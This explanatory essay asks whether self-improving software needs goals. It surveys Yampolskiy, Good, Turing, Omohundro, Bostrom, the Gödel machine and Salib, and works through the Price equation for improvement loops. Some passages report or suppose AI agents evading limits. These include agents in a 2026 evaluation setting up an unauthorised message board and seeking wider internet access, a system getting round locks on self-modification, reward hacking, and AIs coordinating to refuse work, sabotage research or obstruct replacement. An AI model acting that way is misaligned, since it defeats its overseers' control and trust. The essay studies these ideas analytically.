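# Does Self-Improving Software Need Desires or Goals?

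## What does it mean to say that software improves itself without wanting to?

Self-improving software changes its own code, its settings or its successor so that later versions score better on some measure, such as speed, memory use, error rate or test marks. Researchers have discussed such programs since the first electronic computers, at first as a shortcut to artificial intelligence and later also as a possible danger. A program that kept getting better at improving programs might surpass the people who wrote it. By 2026, AI companies were handing much of their own programming and research to language models, though people still did part of the work.

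Many writers describe self-improving software as an agent that has goals and improves itself because a better version would be more likely to reach them. A different account borrows from evolution. A computer makes many slightly different copies of a program, scores each one with a formula, and makes the next batch from the copies that score best. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics in a similar way, and nobody supposes that they are trying to. If programs can get better this way too, then software might improve itself even though nothing in it wants to improve.

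### Three levels of change

Roman Yampolskiy's *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) sorts programs that alter themselves into three levels. At the lowest level, self-modification, a program rewrites its own code without getting better at anything. For example, some computer viruses reshuffle their instructions each time they spread, so they look unfamiliar to antivirus software but do the same damage as before.

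At the next level, self-improvement, the software performs better but its basic method stays the same. For example, a spam filter may adjust its weights whenever its user marks a message as junk. Yampolskiy's own examples are genetic algorithms, which tune a program by breeding and testing variants of it. He expects their gains to shrink quickly after they find the easy improvements, and he thinks such tuning is unlikely to make an algorithm fundamentally more capable.

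Recursive self-improvement makes a system better at improving itself, so that it "gets better at getting better", in Yampolskiy's phrase. In 2015 he called this purely theoretical and knew of no working example. A machinist does something similar by using a lathe to cut the parts of a more accurate lathe, then using the new lathe to cut the parts of a third. Buying a second lathe of the old kind would not count. For the same reason, Yampolskiy excludes a program that only acquires more memory; it would have to engineer a faster type of memory to qualify.

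After many rounds of recursive self-improvement, little of the original code may remain, so it is unclear what has improved itself. Yampolskiy suggests replacing the term with "recursive source-code improvement" and describes the system as trying to create a different system that is better at achieving the same goals. This removes the puzzle about the self, but it introduces trying and goals without any argument that the system must have them. The engineer Eric Drexler goes further and holds that automated AI research has no persisting "self" at all. A loose sense of "self" that covers a program and its successors is enough for asking whether improvement requires a desire.

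### The argument in steps

The terms "fitness function" and "selection" come from evolutionary biology. A fitness function is the rule that scores each variant of a program. For a program that sorts lists, the score might be the time it takes to sort a thousand test lists, with any wrong answer counting as failure. Selection means keeping or copying variants according to their scores. An improvement loop produces variants, scores them, selects among them and starts again.

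"Goal" and "desire" are harder to define. In a weak sense, a system is goal-directed if it tends towards an end state and adjusts to obstacles. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1962) considered the objection that machines cannot have proper motives because they feel neither pleasure nor pain. He replied that homing missiles "behave as if they were motivated", and added that perhaps machines could feel pleasure and pain after all. A missile that turns when its target turns is goal-directed in the weak sense, but it is less clear whether it also has a desire. A desire is at least a state that disposes a system to bring something about. Most people would require more, such as feelings, beliefs or the ability to weigh one want against another, and they disagree about which of these matter.

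With these terms in hand, the argument for self-improvement without wanting runs as follows.

1. A program's score on a measure can rise over time given only variants that inherit from their parents and a rule that keeps the better ones.
2. Neither the production of variants nor the rule for keeping them requires anything to have a desire.
3. The program that comes out of one round can run the next round. So software can improve itself without wanting to.

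Few people would dispute step 1, but keeping the better variants helps only when some variants are better, and most random edits to a working program make it worse or break it. Yampolskiy describes an extreme case, a search through every possible string of source code up to some length for one that provably improves the program. The search would be certain to find an improvement if there were one, but no computer could complete it in practice. The phrase "on a measure" also matters. A sorting program that gives the same answers in half the time has clearly improved, but general-purpose software may get better in one area and worse in another. Yampolskiy points out that it is then hard to claim the new version is an improvement at all.

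Most of the philosophical difficulty is in step 2. The code of a simple loop contains a random number generator, a formula and a comparison between numbers, and no line of it looks like a desire. But if "desire" means any state that disposes a system to bring something about, the stored fitness function could count as one. Step 2 is therefore open to challenge unless desire requires more than such a disposition.

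Step 3 turns a loop that improves software into software that improves itself. Ordinary genetic algorithms do not satisfy it, because one component optimises another without changing itself. Yampolskiy calls this "non-recursive optimization", a term he borrows from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. For example, a loop that evolves sorting programs ends with a fast sorting program, which cannot evolve other programs. To satisfy step 3, the resulting program must be able to produce and score other programs.

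Compilers, which translate a programmer's source code into instructions for a machine, come close to this. An optimising compiler can compile its own source code to produce a faster compiler, which can then do the same. Yampolskiy suggests a gain of perhaps 20% on the first pass and 3% on the second, falling to zero after a few more, though these figures are illustrations, not measurements. The compiler also makes no random variants, so it is relevant only to step 3. Still, it helps to make its own successor over several rounds, and few people would say it wants to run faster. Its gains soon stop, however, and the argument establishes at most that self-improvement without desire is possible. Experiments are needed to find out how far such improvement can go.

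### Where a goal could be

Suppose a delivery firm wants lower fuel bills. Its engineers write a fitness function that scores route-planning programs by the total length of the routes they produce. They run an improvement loop for a week and install the best-scoring program. Does the software want shorter routes?

The engineers want a smaller fuel bill and use distance as a stand-in for it. The loop reduces the distances round after round by discarding the programs that do worse. The evolved program that the loop produces, once installed, finds another way to the same address when a road closes, but it does nothing to make route planners better. A goal might therefore be in the designer, the loop or the evolved program. A goal in one does not guarantee a goal in the others, and their goals may differ. Much of the dispute over whether self-improvement needs goals comes from people looking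 in different places and generalizing what they find to "the system" as a whole.

The main objections to the argument divide along the same lines. Some critics focus on the loop, which tends towards higher scores and recovers from bad variants. It seems to be goal-directed by the same standard as a homing missile. If so, the process had a goal from the start, and step 2 holds only because "desire" means something narrower than "goal".

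One could also grant that the loop has no goal but reply that its designer has one, since somebody chose what to score. On this view, the improvement still depends on a person's want, as it does when a gardener breeds sweeter peas. This reply accepts all three steps but denies that they explain the improvement by themselves, because a higher score would not count as improvement if nobody had a reason for choosing the fitness function.

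The remaining objection is that a loop that selects for success at difficult tasks may produce programs with goals of their own, and by step 3 those programs go on to run later rounds. Self-improvement that began without desire could then continue with it. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected something similar in a 1966 passage that Yampolskiy quotes. Once programs had a genuine capacity for self-improvement, Minsky wrote, "a rapid evolutionary process will begin", and as the machine improved itself and its model of itself, people would start to see the phenomena that they associate with consciousness and intuition. He gave no mechanism for this, but in his forecast these phenomena appear during the improvement, and he does not make them a condition of its starting.

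### Turing's child machine and Good's ultraintelligent machine

People have compared improving a program to evolution for nearly as long as electronic computers have existed. In *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report published after his death, Alan Turing described a "genetical or evolutionary search", which looks for a combination of genes by the criterion of survival value. He used the comparison again in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950). There he estimated that about sixty workers might need fifty years to write by hand a program that could pass for a human in typed conversation, if they threw nothing away. He proposed instead writing a much simpler program that simulated a child's mind, and then educating it.

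An experimenter could not expect to find a good child machine at the first attempt, and would have to teach one, see how well it learned, then try another and compare. In Turing's comparison with evolution, the structure of the child machine corresponds to hereditary material, changes in it correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment takes the place of natural selection.

In this improvement loop, the experimenter selects among the variants and often supplies them too, since Turing expected someone who could trace the cause of a weakness to think of a mutation that would fix it. For that reason, he hoped the process would run faster than evolution. The child machine therefore gives little direct support to step 2, because the process Turing described depends throughout on somebody who wants a better machine.

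Elsewhere in the same discussion, Turing described learning without appealing to wants. He defined a punishment signal as one that makes the events leading up to it unlikely to recur, and a reward signal as one that makes them more likely to. He remarked that these definitions "do not presuppose any feelings on the part of the machine". He also described learning as a search for behaviour that will satisfy "the teacher (or some other criterion)". The words in brackets allow a formula, such as a fitness function, to replace the teacher. In Turing's scheme, however, the experimenter builds the next child machine, so step 3 is missing.

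Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any human being in every intellectual activity. His central argument was that such a machine could design even better machines, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. He concluded that this would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

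This deduction has no premise about what the machine wants, but it does have a gap. A machine's ability to design a better one leads to an explosion only if something puts that ability to use. In two earlier papers Good gave that role to people, so the aim starts with the designer. He wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that a good enough machine "can be put to work designing an even better machine", and he thought it important to give such machines the aim of serving human beings. In 1962 he imagined people educating a machine, teaching it how it was built and asking it to design a larger and more economical one.

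Good treats a machine's own wishes as something that could stop machines from improving. His 1965 paper mentions a story about a machine that refused to design a better one because it "did not wish to be put out of a job". In his best-known sentence, he wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. Yampolskiy quotes the sentence without this condition. Good had already considered in 1962 that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself, and he suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. A selfish machine can therefore improve itself on this account, but in these passages Good uses selfishness to explain why improvement might stall, not why it would happen.

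People can ask the first machine to design a better one, but they may not be there to ask the fifth. In his 1965 abstract, Good wrote that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones. He did not try to guess what principles they would use, or say what would keep them designing new machines. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) attributed this persistence to the machine's own goals.

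## Why has self-improvement been thought to come from goals?

A machine that can design its own successor might still never do so. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost any goal would give it a reason to improve itself. A program with the goal of winning at chess has a reason to become better at chess, because it would then win more games. The same holds for proving theorems or delivering parcels. On this account, nobody has to build in a wish to improve, because that wish follows from the goal and some understanding of what would help achieve it.

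### From a goal to a better system

The argument starts with Omohundro's (2009) definition of an intelligent system as one that tries to achieve a goal by taking the actions most likely to achieve it. The definition comes from *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference presentation. It applies whatever the goal is, and whether engineers build the system from neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. The rest of the argument has four steps.

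1. The system looks ahead, estimates what each possible action would lead to, and chooses the actions that it believes will best serve its goal.
2. One of the things it can do is change its own software or hardware.
3. Some changes would damage it, but others would help it reach its goal for as long as it runs.
4. It will therefore look for the helpful changes and make them. If it does not understand its own workings well enough, it will study them first.

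Step 3 depends on how long the system expects to run. Suppose a chess program wins 50 games a day and could spend ten days rewriting itself to win 51. It would give up 500 wins during the rewrite and need another 500 days to recover them. The program should make the change if it has ten years ahead of it, but not if its owner will switch it off after one. Omohundro writes that helpful changes "last forever", so he evidently has long-running systems in mind.

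Step 1 requires a system to have some model of itself, as well as being goal-directed in the weak sense. A homing missile adjusts its course, but it has no model of its own guidance software and cannot work out that better software would hit more targets. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* similarly suggests that reinforcement learning agents, which are programs that learn by maximising a numerical reward, may be unable to improve their own hardware because they do not model themselves. Omohundro expects a system with a poor model of itself to improve that model, but the system must already represent itself to some extent to see any benefit in doing so.

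A reward-maximising agent might also find a way to raise its reward without doing its task. Omohundro gives the example of a chess robot whose goal is to make the number in its win counter as large as possible. It could stop playing chess and increase the number directly. He thinks designers can avoid this by defining the goal as what they want to happen in the world. The example suggests that having a goal may not lead to self-improvement, because the robot could reach a perfect score without getting any better at chess.

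A system that modifies itself also risks changing its goal. Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books until a mutation, or a suggestion from an arsonist, gives it the goal of burning them, which is a disaster by the standard of its original goal. He therefore expects a system to think carefully before modifying itself and to write down its exact goal as a utility function, a formula that assigns each possible outcome a number for how desirable it is. The system would then protect the formula from change, except in a few odd cases, while it improved everything else.

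In the 2008 paper he calls these tendencies "drives" because they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom found the word misleading. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he points out that nobody would normally speak of a human drive to fill out tax returns, although most people have good reasons to do it. A machine could likewise improve itself because doing so serves its goal, without feeling any urge to. So the argument requires the machine to have a goal and foresight, but not feelings. Whether it also requires a desire depends on what counts as one.

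### Could designers build in an aversion to change?

If having a goal leads a system to improve itself, designers might try to prevent this, for example by locking the system out of its own machine code. Omohundro replies that an intelligent system would treat the lock as another problem to solve to reach its goal.

He then considers an internal restraint, a revulsion that makes the system feel nauseous at the thought of altering its source code. He replies that the original incentive would remain. The chess program would still win more games with better algorithms, so it would look for a way to get them without touching its source code. It could build a separate program and pass the difficult calculations to it. It could also add an interpreted layer, a second program that the first one reads and carries out. People do something similar when they change the formulas in a spreadsheet, which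 alters what the computer calculates without changing the spreadsheet software.

This reply works well against an aversion to one particular act, but less well against an aversion to the result. If a system strongly disliked the existence of any more capable version of itself, however it came about, building a clever assistant would not get around that aversion. Omohundro's 2008 paper allows for this by making an exception for restrictions that designers formulate extremely carefully. Such a restriction would be difficult to formulate because somebody would have to decide whether a faster processor or a borrowed calculator makes a system "more capable".

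In the talk, Omohundro calls trying to stop such systems from improving "a hopeless task" and describes self-improvement as "in some sense a force of nature". His example is the human self-improvement industry, which he puts at $8 billion a year. The industry's size is evidence that many people want to improve, but many others never buy self-improvement books, and what is true of people may not be true of chess programs.

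### Cognitive enhancement as an instrumental goal

Bostrom generalized the idea. He distinguishes final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues only because they help it reach another goal. He holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so we can't infer a machine's final goals from its intelligence. But he argues that some instrumental goals would help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them, a claim he calls the instrumental convergence thesis. The instrumental goals he lists include self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better technology, more resources, and cognitive enhancement, which means improving one's own rationality and intelligence.

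He argues that cognitive enhancement helps an agent because better reasoning leads to better decisions, which make the agent more likely to achieve its final goals. He makes a similar point about technology, saying that a software agent might value more efficient algorithms because they would let it run faster on the same hardware.

Bostrom also lists circumstances in which an agent would have little use for more intelligence. It might have reliable experts to consult, the enhancement might take more time, effort or storage than it was worth, or the agent might have a final goal that involves not knowing something. He mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. He expects an agent to value enhancement very highly in at least one special case, when its goals have hardly any upper limit and it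 can become the first superintelligence and shape the future as it prefers. This is a narrower claim than Omohundro's, which attributes a drive towards self-improvement to almost all AIs.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow thinks that even the narrower claim rests on a hasty inference from what would be useful to an agent to what the agent will do. He writes that being a billionaire would help him pursue his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because of the time it would take and the chance of failure. Likewise, an AI whose only goal is to fetch a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and enhance its own cognition, because that would delay getting the milk.

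To test the thesis, Gallow represents an AI's desires as a function that scores each way the world could turn out by how well it satisfies them. He then supposes that the AI's desires are drawn at random from all such functions. For any two actions with different expected consequences, he proves that infinitely many sets of desires favour one action and infinitely many favour the other. This proof alone doesn't refute the thesis, which is about what is likely. But he also concludes that an AI with random desires is no more likely than not to choose to enhance its cognition. He does find that such an AI is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later.

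The last of these could favour self-improvement in some situations, because a more capable system may have more options later. Gallow warns against equating it with a general bias towards power, and more options also take longer to choose between. The random draw is the weaker part of his case. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, object that the goals future systems will really have are what matter, and that human intentions and training methods will probably constrain them. A company might train a system for years of open-ended scientific research, which gives much more reason for self-improvement than fetching milk does. The same objection counts against arguments for convergence that rely on what would help with most conceivable goals.

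In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Nathaniel Sharadin argues that Bostrom's reasoning needs an account of what it means for an action to "promote" a goal, and that the accounts philosophers have offered so far do not support Bostrom's alarming conclusions. On one account, an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved than some alternative would, but then we need to know which alternative. Sharadin discusses acquiring extreme amounts of physical resources, but a similar question arises for self-improvement. Rewriting its code might make a robot more likely to deliver the milk than sitting still would, but less likely than walking to the shop would.

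Some evidence on instrumental goals now comes from how AI agents behave. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents in an OpenAI security evaluation were given tasks that were, by mistake, impossible to solve legitimately. They set up an unauthorised message board and tried to get better internet access. Ajeya Cotra, who helped to investigate, said the agents often reasoned that such access was a generic capability that might help the group. This resembles the reasoning Bostrom describes. But Cotra describes a search for resources, and agents that seek resources need not also try to improve their own programs.

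### The Gödel machine

A system that improves itself to serve a goal needs a way to tell which changes would help. In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a strict test in his design for the Gödel machine, named after the logician Kurt Gödel. The machine is a program that can rewrite its own code, but only after it has proved mathematically that the rewrite would serve its goal.

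The goal takes the form of a utility function. In a typical version, it is the total reward that the machine can expect from the present moment until the end of its life:

u(s) = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) | s ]

Here s is the machine's present state, including its code, t is the present time, T is the end of the machine's life, and r is the reward at each moment. E is the expected value, the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability.

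Suppose the task is to find a short round trip through a set of towns within one hour. The only reward comes at the end and equals 1 divided by the length in kilometres of the best route found. A 200-kilometre route gives a reward of 0.005 and a 160-kilometre route gives 0.00625, so maximising the reward means finding the shortest route possible within the hour.

The machine starts with an ordinary program for finding routes. A proof searcher runs alongside it, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the cost of each operation, the rewards, the surroundings and the machine's own initial code. The searcher looks for a new program and a proof that switching to it now has a higher expected utility than continuing with the present one. As soon as the searcher finds such a proof, the machine switches to the new program.

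The test is stricter than it may seem because continuing with the present program includes continuing to search for other rewrites. If one rewrite would lead to a route of 180 kilometres, but another minute of searching would find one that leads to 160, switching now would be worse than waiting, so the machine could not correctly prove that it should switch. The same test applies to the utility function itself. Schmidhuber concluded that the machine could alter this function only after proving that the change was useful according to the present one. For example, a Gödel machine that valued books could not change its utility function to favour burning them unless it first proved that the change was useful by its current values.

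An improvement loop also compares numbers, but only after running the variant. A Gödel machine must prove that a change is worthwhile before making it, so it depends on foresight just as Omohundro's argument does. The design also shows that a goal can be just a formula, in this case for expected reward. The proof searcher would work the same way whether or not the machine felt anything.

Nobody has built a full Gödel machine. Gödel proved that any consistent formal system that covers ordinary arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove, and some of these may be statements that a particular rewrite would help. The machine would miss these improvements even with unlimited computing power, but this would not prevent anyone from building one. The practical obstacle is the computation needed to find proofs. With only ten options at each step, there would be 10^30 possible sequences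 of thirty steps, and a useful proof about a large program could be far longer. The machine would also need an accurate formal description of its surroundings, which is feasible for a list of towns but very hard for a hospital or a stock market. Programmers usually test a change because they cannot prove that it will help, and the Darwin Gödel Machine, a later system, also relies on tests.

### Why a system with a goal might refuse

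Without a proof, a system that improves itself might create something that works against its goal. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024), a law professor, argues that this risk would lead many AIs not to improve themselves. Salib applies the usual reasons people should fear a more capable AI to an AI deciding whether to build one. The successor might have different goals. Whatever its goals, it would have reasons to acquire resources and protect itself, and it would be better at both than its maker.

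An AI might try to avoid this by copying its own objective function, the formula that scored it during training, into the successor. Salib imagines an AI that gets credit for every paper clip it makes. If the successor gets credit only for the paper clips the successor makes, the two compete for the same metal, and the successor is stronger.

Sharing one score between them would remove that rivalry, but they might still pursue different things. A trained system may learn a goal that only coincided with a high score during training. In one experiment that Salib describes, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests with keys, in an environment that always had more chests than keys. When they then gave it twice as many keys as chests, it gathered every available key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. In the same way, the paper-clip AI might have learned to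 value bending metal, while its successor discovers that casting is faster and learns to value casting. The successor would make more paper clips, but by the first AI's values it would be wasting metal that could have been bent.

The AI could solve the problem if it could find its own learned goal and transfer it exactly. But that goal would be spread across billions of numerical parameters that nobody knows how to interpret, and Salib sees no reason why the AI would be much better at interpreting them than people are. He accepts that running the same program on faster hardware would be less risky, but he thinks the change in speed might still produce new priorities.

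Salib writes in a footnote that readers can take the talk of fearing and valuing as metaphor. His argument needs only an AI that can carry out complex plans to maximise its objective, since such an AI would act as if it had fears and reasons. A Gödel machine that found no proof would also leave its code alone, and we could explain this without saying it was afraid.

Salib argues that whether an AI would refuse to improve itself depends on the order in which it gains three capabilities: improving itself, recognising the risk from a more capable successor, and aligning that successor. Aligning the successor means making sure it pursues the original AI's goals. There are six possible orders.

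| Order in which the capabilities arrive | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| Improve, recognise, align | Improves itself at first, stops on recognising the risk, and resumes once it can align a successor |
| Improve, align, recognise | Improves itself without stopping |
| Recognise, improve, align | Holds back until it can align a successor |
| Recognise, align, improve | Holds back until it has the other two capabilities |
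| Align, recognise, improve | Improves itself as soon as it can |
| Align, improve, recognise | Improves itself as soon as it can |

An AI therefore holds back whenever it recognises the risk before it can remove that risk. Salib considers the third order the most likely because, in his view, it runs from the easiest capability to the hardest. To recognise the risk, an AI has to understand that it has goals and that a stronger system might have different ones. To improve itself deliberately, it also needs expertise in machine learning. Alignment is harder still, since there seem to be many more ways to build a capable system than to build one that is also aligned. He points out that most people can follow the argument that AI is dangerous, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment.

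From this he predicts that progress will level off for a time when AIs reach roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". That condition makes the prediction hard to test, since the language models that help with research at AI companies do so because people assigned them the work. Salib also thinks AIs might coordinate a refusal more easily than people can, perhaps by showing one another their code, and might even sabotage human research. If AI ability kept rising, it would therefore be unclear whether the AIs had failed to recognise the risk or had been unable to stop their makers.

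His ranking also leaves out how much an AI might lose by refusing. Suppose an AI expects its owners to replace it next month with a model that has quite different goals. A successor with a 30% chance of sharing its goals might then be better than no successor. Salib notes that people are likely to stop running obsolete models, but he treats this as a reason for AIs to obstruct new ones, when for some AIs it could equally be a reason to gamble on making their own.

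Joshua Gans had reached a related conclusion by 2017 using formal economic models. Salib calls Gans's unpublished paper the only earlier academic work to investigate formally whether an AI that could improve itself would have an incentive to do so. According to Salib, Gans assumed that an AI could improve itself only by creating narrower models that specialise in accumulating power, and that it could not solve the alignment problem. Salib considers both assumptions debatable and tries to avoid them. He allows that an AI might one day solve alignment, so the order in which AI gains its abilities matters a great deal to his argument.

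Bales and colleagues point out that an AI could have some of the usual instrumental goals without having the others. It could have good reasons to protect itself and gather resources, and decline to improve itself for the same reasons. Salib's paper-clip AI has two conflicting instrumental goals, because greater ability would help it make paper clips but might also end its existence or change its goal. Omohundro saw that a system could damage its goals by changing itself, and expected it to be careful. The dispute is therefore largely about whether care is enough. A system would have little to fear from improving itself if it could check its successor's goals, but otherwise it might do better to stay as it was.

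### Sufficient or necessary?

Omohundro claims that a system with a goal, enough foresight and the ability to change itself will almost always be driven to improve itself. He does not argue that a system must have a goal to improve itself, so an improvement loop that made programs better without having desires or goals would not contradict him.

The two claims are easy to confuse because Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that is attempting to accomplish a goal. This definition excludes software that does not act on a goal, however capable, even though his phrase "almost every sufficiently powerful AI system" seems to include it. Drexler likewise holds that instrumental convergence applies only to systems that act on final goals.

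If Salib is right, a goal is not sufficient for self-improvement either, even in a system that has foresight and can change itself. Such a system may work out exactly how to become more capable and decide against it. Goals would then explain both why some systems improve themselves and why others choose not to.

An essay in MIT Technology Review comes closer to treating motivation as necessary. It argues that if machines become able to devise more intelligent machines, people should find a way to build in motivation and a continuing desire to pass it on to each new generation. Otherwise, a more intelligent machine might think of so many possibilities that it lost sight of building the next one. This worry is reasonable for a machine that chooses its own projects, but it applies less to an improvement loop, which starts another round because its code tells the computer to repeat.

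Salib argues more directly that goals are necessary, but only for intentional self-improvement. An agent with no awareness of goals, he writes, "knows of no dimension along which to improve itself". But in an improvement loop, the fitness function supplies the dimension. A sorting program can get faster without any awareness that speed matters, if something else times each version and discards the slow ones.

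He accepts that people might improve AI using narrow AI tools that have no awareness of goals, and he considers this a serious danger, but he does not count it as self-improvement in his sense. He also allows that an AI might improve "by fluke" through external selection. He expects such gains to come less reliably than gains from deliberate research, but he gives no measurements. How reliably they come depends on how often a change to a program improves it and how well the fitness function identifies those improvements.

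## How can variation and a fitness function improve a program?

A programmer can write an improvement loop in a few lines:

```
start with a population of programs
repeat:
    score each program with the fitness function
    copy the programs, making more copies of those with higher scores
    change some of the copies at random
    replace the old population with the copies
```

Suppose the programs sort lists, and the fitness function counts how many of ten tests each one passes. The programs must differ in their scores, or selection can't favor any of them. Copies must resemble their originals, or a good program's offspring would be no better than a bad one's. The variation operator, which here makes random edits, must sometimes produce a better program.

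No part of the loop has to foresee, represent or prefer the improved program. The variation operator doesn't need to predict which edits will help, because each edit is tested afterwards. The fitness function can give a program 6 out of 10 without containing a description of a program that would get 10. The copying step only compares scores. If the scores counted failed tests instead, it would run in the same way and the programs would get worse.

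Natural selection doesn't need foresight either. Frank (2012) points out in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* that it starts without information about how fit each type of organism is. Populations accumulate that information as some types leave more descendants than others.

### Selection and copying errors

In the early 1970s, George Price derived an equation that separates the effect of selection from everything else that changes a population. Let q_i be the share of the population that belongs to type i, f_i the score of that type, and f̄ the average score. If programs leave copies in proportion to their scores, the share of the next population that descends from type i is

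q_i′ = q_i × f_i / f̄

Now take anything we can measure about a program, such as its length, and call it z_i. Copying may alter it, so let z_i′ be its average among the copies of type i. The average over the whole population then changes by

Δz̄ = Σ q_i′ z_i′ − Σ q_i z_i

Adding and subtracting Σ q_i′ z_i divides this change into two parts:

Δz̄ = Σ (q_i′ − q_i) z_i + Σ q_i′ (z_i′ − z_i)

The part with (q_i′ − q_i) is the effect of selection, because it comes from some types leaving more copies than others. The part with (z_i′ − z_i) is the effect of copying, because it comes from copies differing from their originals. Since q_i′ − q_i equals q_i (f_i / f̄ − 1), the effect of selection is the covariance of score and z, divided by the average score. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. This gives the usual form of the Price equation, in which E is the average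 over the original population:

Δz̄ = Cov(f, z) / f̄ + E(f Δz) / f̄

The equation also covers features that the fitness function doesn't measure, such as program length. Suppose four programs pass 2, 4, 6 and 8 of the ten tests and are 100, 200, 300 and 400 lines long. Copying them in proportion to their scores raises the average length from 250 lines to 300.

If z is the score itself, the covariance becomes the variance of the scores, which measures how widely they are spread around their average. With perfect copying, the effect of copying is zero, which leaves

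Δf̄ = Var(f) / f̄

This is a version of the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the statistician R. A. Fisher published in 1930. A variance cannot be negative, so the average score cannot fall. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) derives the theorem in this form and shows that the average keeps rising until every program has the best score in the original population. When copying is imperfect, the formula gives only the part of the change that selection causes.

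The four sorting programs show both effects.

| Tests passed | Share before selection | Share after selection |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 10% |
| 4 | 25% | 20% |
| 6 | 25% | 30% |
| 8 | 25% | 40% |

Before selection, the average and the variance are both 5, so the theorem predicts a gain of 5/5 = 1, and the average does rise to 6. The variance falls to 4, so a second round of perfect copying would add only 4/6, or about 0.67. More rounds of perfect copying can't raise the average above 8, because no program in the population passes more than 8 tests.

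The loop needs new variants to produce a program that passes nine tests, but random edits usually do harm. If these edits make programs fail 1.5 more tests on average, the population's average drops from 6 to 4.5, which is lower than before selection. An average loss of exactly one test would cancel the gain from selection, so selection alone doesn't guarantee improvement. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) describes this interaction as a balance between selective improvement and "transmission decay".

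Engineers can keep an unchanged copy of their best program until a variant beats it. If the scores are accurate, the best score then never falls, even when most variants are much worse. Suppose one random edit in fifty turns the program that passes eight tests into one that passes nine. A batch of 100 edited copies has an 87% chance of containing at least one improvement. If only one edit in a million helps, the chance falls to 0.01%, and the loop could run for a very long time without any gain.

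Some biologists think the Price equation explains very little. Frank quotes Nowak and Highfield, who call it "the mathematical equivalent of a tautology", and van Veelen and colleagues, who compare it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice to score one goal more than your opponent. Frank agrees that the equation is true of any population by definition, but he values it for separating selection from other causes. In the sorting example, the equation shows that we need to measure the effect of errors, but somebody still has to do the measuring to find that 1.5 tests are lost to them. *Hybrid Evolutionary Computation for Continuous Optimization* (2013) uses the equation to find out how much of a loop's progress comes from selection and how much from the operators that produce variants.

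### Why the best program can lose

Random changes can also let a lower-scoring program displace a higher-scoring one. This can happen when almost any edit to the higher-scoring program makes its copies much worse, while most edited copies of the other score about as well as their parent. If the edits are large enough, the lower-scoring program leaves more descendants in the long run. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest" because, on a landscape where height is score and similar programs lie close together, the winning program sits on a low, broad hill rather than a tall, narrow peak.

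Harris works out the effect for peaks shaped like a bell curve. The population on a peak eventually grows in each round by a factor of

λ = f_max × [2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν))]^(d/2), where ν = σ² / s²

Here f_max is the height of the peak, s is its width, σ is the typical size of a mutation and d is the number of settings that mutate. With two such settings, a peak of height 10 that is as wide as a typical mutation has a growth factor of 3.8. A hill of height 6 that is five times as wide has a growth factor of 4.9, so its programs take over although the best one scores 40% lower. Harris cites experiments on viruses that confirmed this prediction.

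This is sometimes an advantage for software, because a program that still works after small changes may be easier to maintain than one that depends on two perfectly chosen numbers. But someone who only wants the highest score would have to make smaller edits or keep exact copies of the best program, which stay on the peak.

### What the no-free-lunch theorems imply

A loop that edits its best programs relies on similar programs having similar scores. The no-free-lunch theorems cover the case where we assume no such relation. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, explains that all search methods, including choosing candidates at random, perform equally well when we average over every possible way of assigning scores to the candidates.

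Suppose there are three programs, A, B and C, and each either passes or fails a test, so there are eight possible sets of results. If A passes, four sets remain. B and C each pass in two of them, so A's result doesn't help us choose which program to try next. This is true even if B differs from A only by a comma and C is gibberish, because the calculation gives every set of results equal weight, whether or not similar programs get similar results in it.

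A method that moves towards better scores therefore has no advantage, on average, over one that moves towards worse scores. Its losses on some problems cancel its gains on others.

But Wolpert does not claim that real problems are all equally likely. He treats the equal weighting as a mathematical tool for comparing search methods. In his account, a method does well when it is "aligned" with the problems people give it. He thinks that many years of research on finding short routes between cities have presumably produced methods that suit the route problems researchers care about. He also warns that it isn't enough to point out that real problems are not all equally likely. To choose a method, someone still has to say how it fits the problems.

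Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, state exactly when the result holds for a finite set of problems. Every problem in the set must be equally likely, and shuffling the scores among the candidates must always produce another problem in the set. They conclude that the kinds of problem that matter in practice are unlikely to meet this condition. Tests of sorting programs don't seem to meet it. If we shuffled the scores, a blank file might pass every test, and a working program might fail them all after someone corrected a spelling mistake in a comment.

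The theorems therefore imply that variation and selection can improve a program only if the variation operator suits the fitness function. A designer usually ensures this, for example by choosing edits that keep most of a working program intact. The theorems give foresight no advantage, because they cover any rule for choosing the next candidate from past results. Wolpert treats a scientist's procedure for choosing between hypotheses as another algorithm. Omohundro's self-improving chess program would also need its expectations to match the problems it faced.

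### Letting the size of changes evolve

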